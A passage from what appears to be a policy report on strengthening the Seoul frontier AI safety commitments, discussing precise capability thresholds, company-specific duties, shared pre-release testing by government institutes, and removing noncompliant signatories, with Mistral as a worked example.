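Government testers could check these thresholds if the wording were precise enough. Pistillo cites British government guidance that thresholds should rest on specific observations, so that different people with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. The phrase "meaningfully improved assistance" in OpenAI's first framework failed this test because two careful readers could easily interpret it differently.

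A common threshold would also be harder to negotiate than twenty private ones. Companies just below it would have a reason to push it higher, and those already above it to define the safeguards as whatever they currently do. Even a good threshold would need occasional revision, because an ability that is dangerous against today's software may be much less so once defenders have better tools. The terms should require a public explanation for each revision, because otherwise the threshold would move with the frontier.

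### Duties that fit a company's business

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang and colleagues recommend that governments tailor commitments to each company or to its role in the supply chain. As a precedent, they cite the commitments the White House obtained in 2024 against sexual images made or shared without consent, in which Meta and Microsoft took on different duties based on the platforms each runs.

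A version for the lagging signatories might look like this. The duties are illustrative.

| What the company does | Example | A duty that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes model weights | Technology Innovation Institute | Decide before training which test results would keep the weights private |
| Sells models that customers run on their own computers | Cohere | Test before sale, and agree with customers who watches for misuse |
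| Builds on another developer's model | 01.AI | Check whether its changes removed safeguards or added dangerous skills |
| Puts several models into consumer services | Naver | Test the models it buys as well as its own, and report serious incidents |

A company's duties would change whenever its business changed, as 01.AI's business did soon after it joined the Seoul list. Six months after signing, each company could publish the kind of report that Wang and colleagues recommend, so that others could check its compliance.

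Tailoring commitments to each company lets companies argue for terms that suit them. Cohere used its focus on business customers to justify a framework without any catastrophic thresholds, and a government that negotiated separately with Cohere might have accepted that argument. Separate terms also make companies harder to compare, and a company with several roles might keep its promises in one role while neglecting the others. A short common minimum would limit these problems. Anyone who trains a general-purpose model could test for the same few dangers and take on tailored duties in addition.

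### Testing that companies share

Several of these designs ask lagging developers for tests they may not be able to run well. A government institute or an industry body could run them instead. The developer would submit its model a few weeks before release and pay a modest fee. If a result was close to a threshold, the tester would run fuller tests, and the developer would hold the release until these were finished.

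Having one institute test for all the lagging signatories should save money, because the expensive part is building the tests and hiring people who understand them. At the earlier illustration's $600,000 a year each, the twelve companies would spend $7.2 million a year testing separately. If an institute could do the work for $2 million a year plus $50,000 for each company, the total would be $2.6 million.

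The British and American institutes already test some lagging developers' models, but the published results for GLM-5.2 came after the model was available for anyone to download. Few companies had arranged for testing before release. Wang and colleagues found that only OpenAI and Anthropic, of the sixteen companies that signed the White House commitments, had agreements by the end of 2024 that gave the American institute direct access to their models. Industry testing would have even less to build on, since the Frontier Model Forum publishes technical reports on writing frameworks but had no lagging signatory among its members.

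The main difficulty would be testing capacity. An institute with forty testers will sensibly test the most capable models first, and a start-up that has waited two months may release its model untested. Illinois legislators had a similar argument over the yearly audits in a state AI bill. *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make very subjective judgements without national standards. Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, replied that small specialist firms and the large accounting firms could do the work. The legislators kept the audits but delayed their start from 2027 to 2028.

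National loyalties could also interfere with testing. A South Korean institute might be lenient with Naver, and Z.ai is unlikely to send unreleased weights to London or Washington. The institutes could partly solve this by agreeing on the same tests and letting each country run them itself, though outsiders would then have to trust the results. A shared service that accepted every applicant would still make it hard for a company to claim that it cannot find a qualified evaluator, which the European code accepts as a reason to go without one.

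### Removal from the list

These terms will achieve little if companies can ignore them and remain on the list. Governments could set a deadline, warn the companies that miss it, and remove those that have still not complied a year later.

Companies that join the United Nations Global Compact, a voluntary programme that began in 2000, promise to follow principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption, and to report on their progress every year. From the mid-2000s the Compact publicly marked companies that failed to report and expelled those that still did not report. It had removed about 630 companies by mid-2008 and several thousand within a few more years, many of them small.

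Estefania Amer found in 2018 that companies' share prices fell slightly after the Compact marked them for failing to report, so investors seem to have noticed. A 2015 study by Daniel Berliner and Aseem Prakash compared about 3,000 American companies from 2000 to 2010 and found that members did better than non-members on superficial measures but worse on the costly ones that mattered more. The Compact did not verify the reports, so a company could stay in by sending a poor one.

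The effect of removing noncompliant companies from the Seoul commitments would depend on what counted as complying. If the British and South Korean governments had removed every company without a safety framework in February 2026, a year after the deadline, twelve of the twenty would have remained. If they had also required capability thresholds, which the commitments call for, they would also have removed Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA. Of the nine companies left, only G42 and Magic would have been lagging developers.

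Outsiders would learn much more about the members from a list like that. But it would also have lost Z.ai and Mistral, whose cooperation is worth more than G42's because their models are more capable. Neither company has shown much sign of caring about public criticism, so expelling them might simply end discussions with them. Expulsions would also be awkward for the hosts, since the South Korean government would have had to remove Samsung, the country's largest company, from a list the government had helped create. An independent secretariat with fixed rules could expel members more easily than a minister could, but the Seoul commitments have no secretariat.

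A public warning may be the more useful part of the procedure. The company gets a second deadline and stays on the list in the meantime, with a label that customers and journalists can see.

### Mistral under two sets of terms

The choice between a lighter tier and fixed thresholds would make a real difference to Mistral. Suppose it trains two open-weight models in a year. The one it finishes in spring does poorly on cyber tests. The one it finishes in autumn does as well as GPT-5.3-Codex, but by then the leading companies have much better models.

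| | Seoul text, if the frontier moves | Lighter tier | Fixed thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| On joining | Publish a framework | Name a responsible officer | Publish a framework with thresholds and safeguards |
| Spring model | No duties | Test it and publish the scores | Test it against the thresholds |
| Autumn model | No duties, because better models exist | Write a full framework before releasing it | Keep the weights private unless the promised safeguards are in place |

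The lighter tier saves Mistral some work in spring. But in autumn, the company has to write its rules just before a launch, and it could easily write ones that let it publish the weights. Under fixed thresholds, it would have settled those rules in advance. Publishing weights is a large part of how Mistral competes, so it would probably resist these terms more than Cohere would.

Governments could apply one part of the stricter design to the lighter tier by asking each open-weight developer, when it joins, to state which test result would lead it to keep a model's weights private. The statement would take a page and would give outsiders something specific to check in autumn.

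European law already requires Mistral to manage severe risks if its models were trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, so either design would mainly make its decisions public. Naver appears to be below every threshold, and even the lighter tier would require more testing for severe risks than it promises in its current framework.
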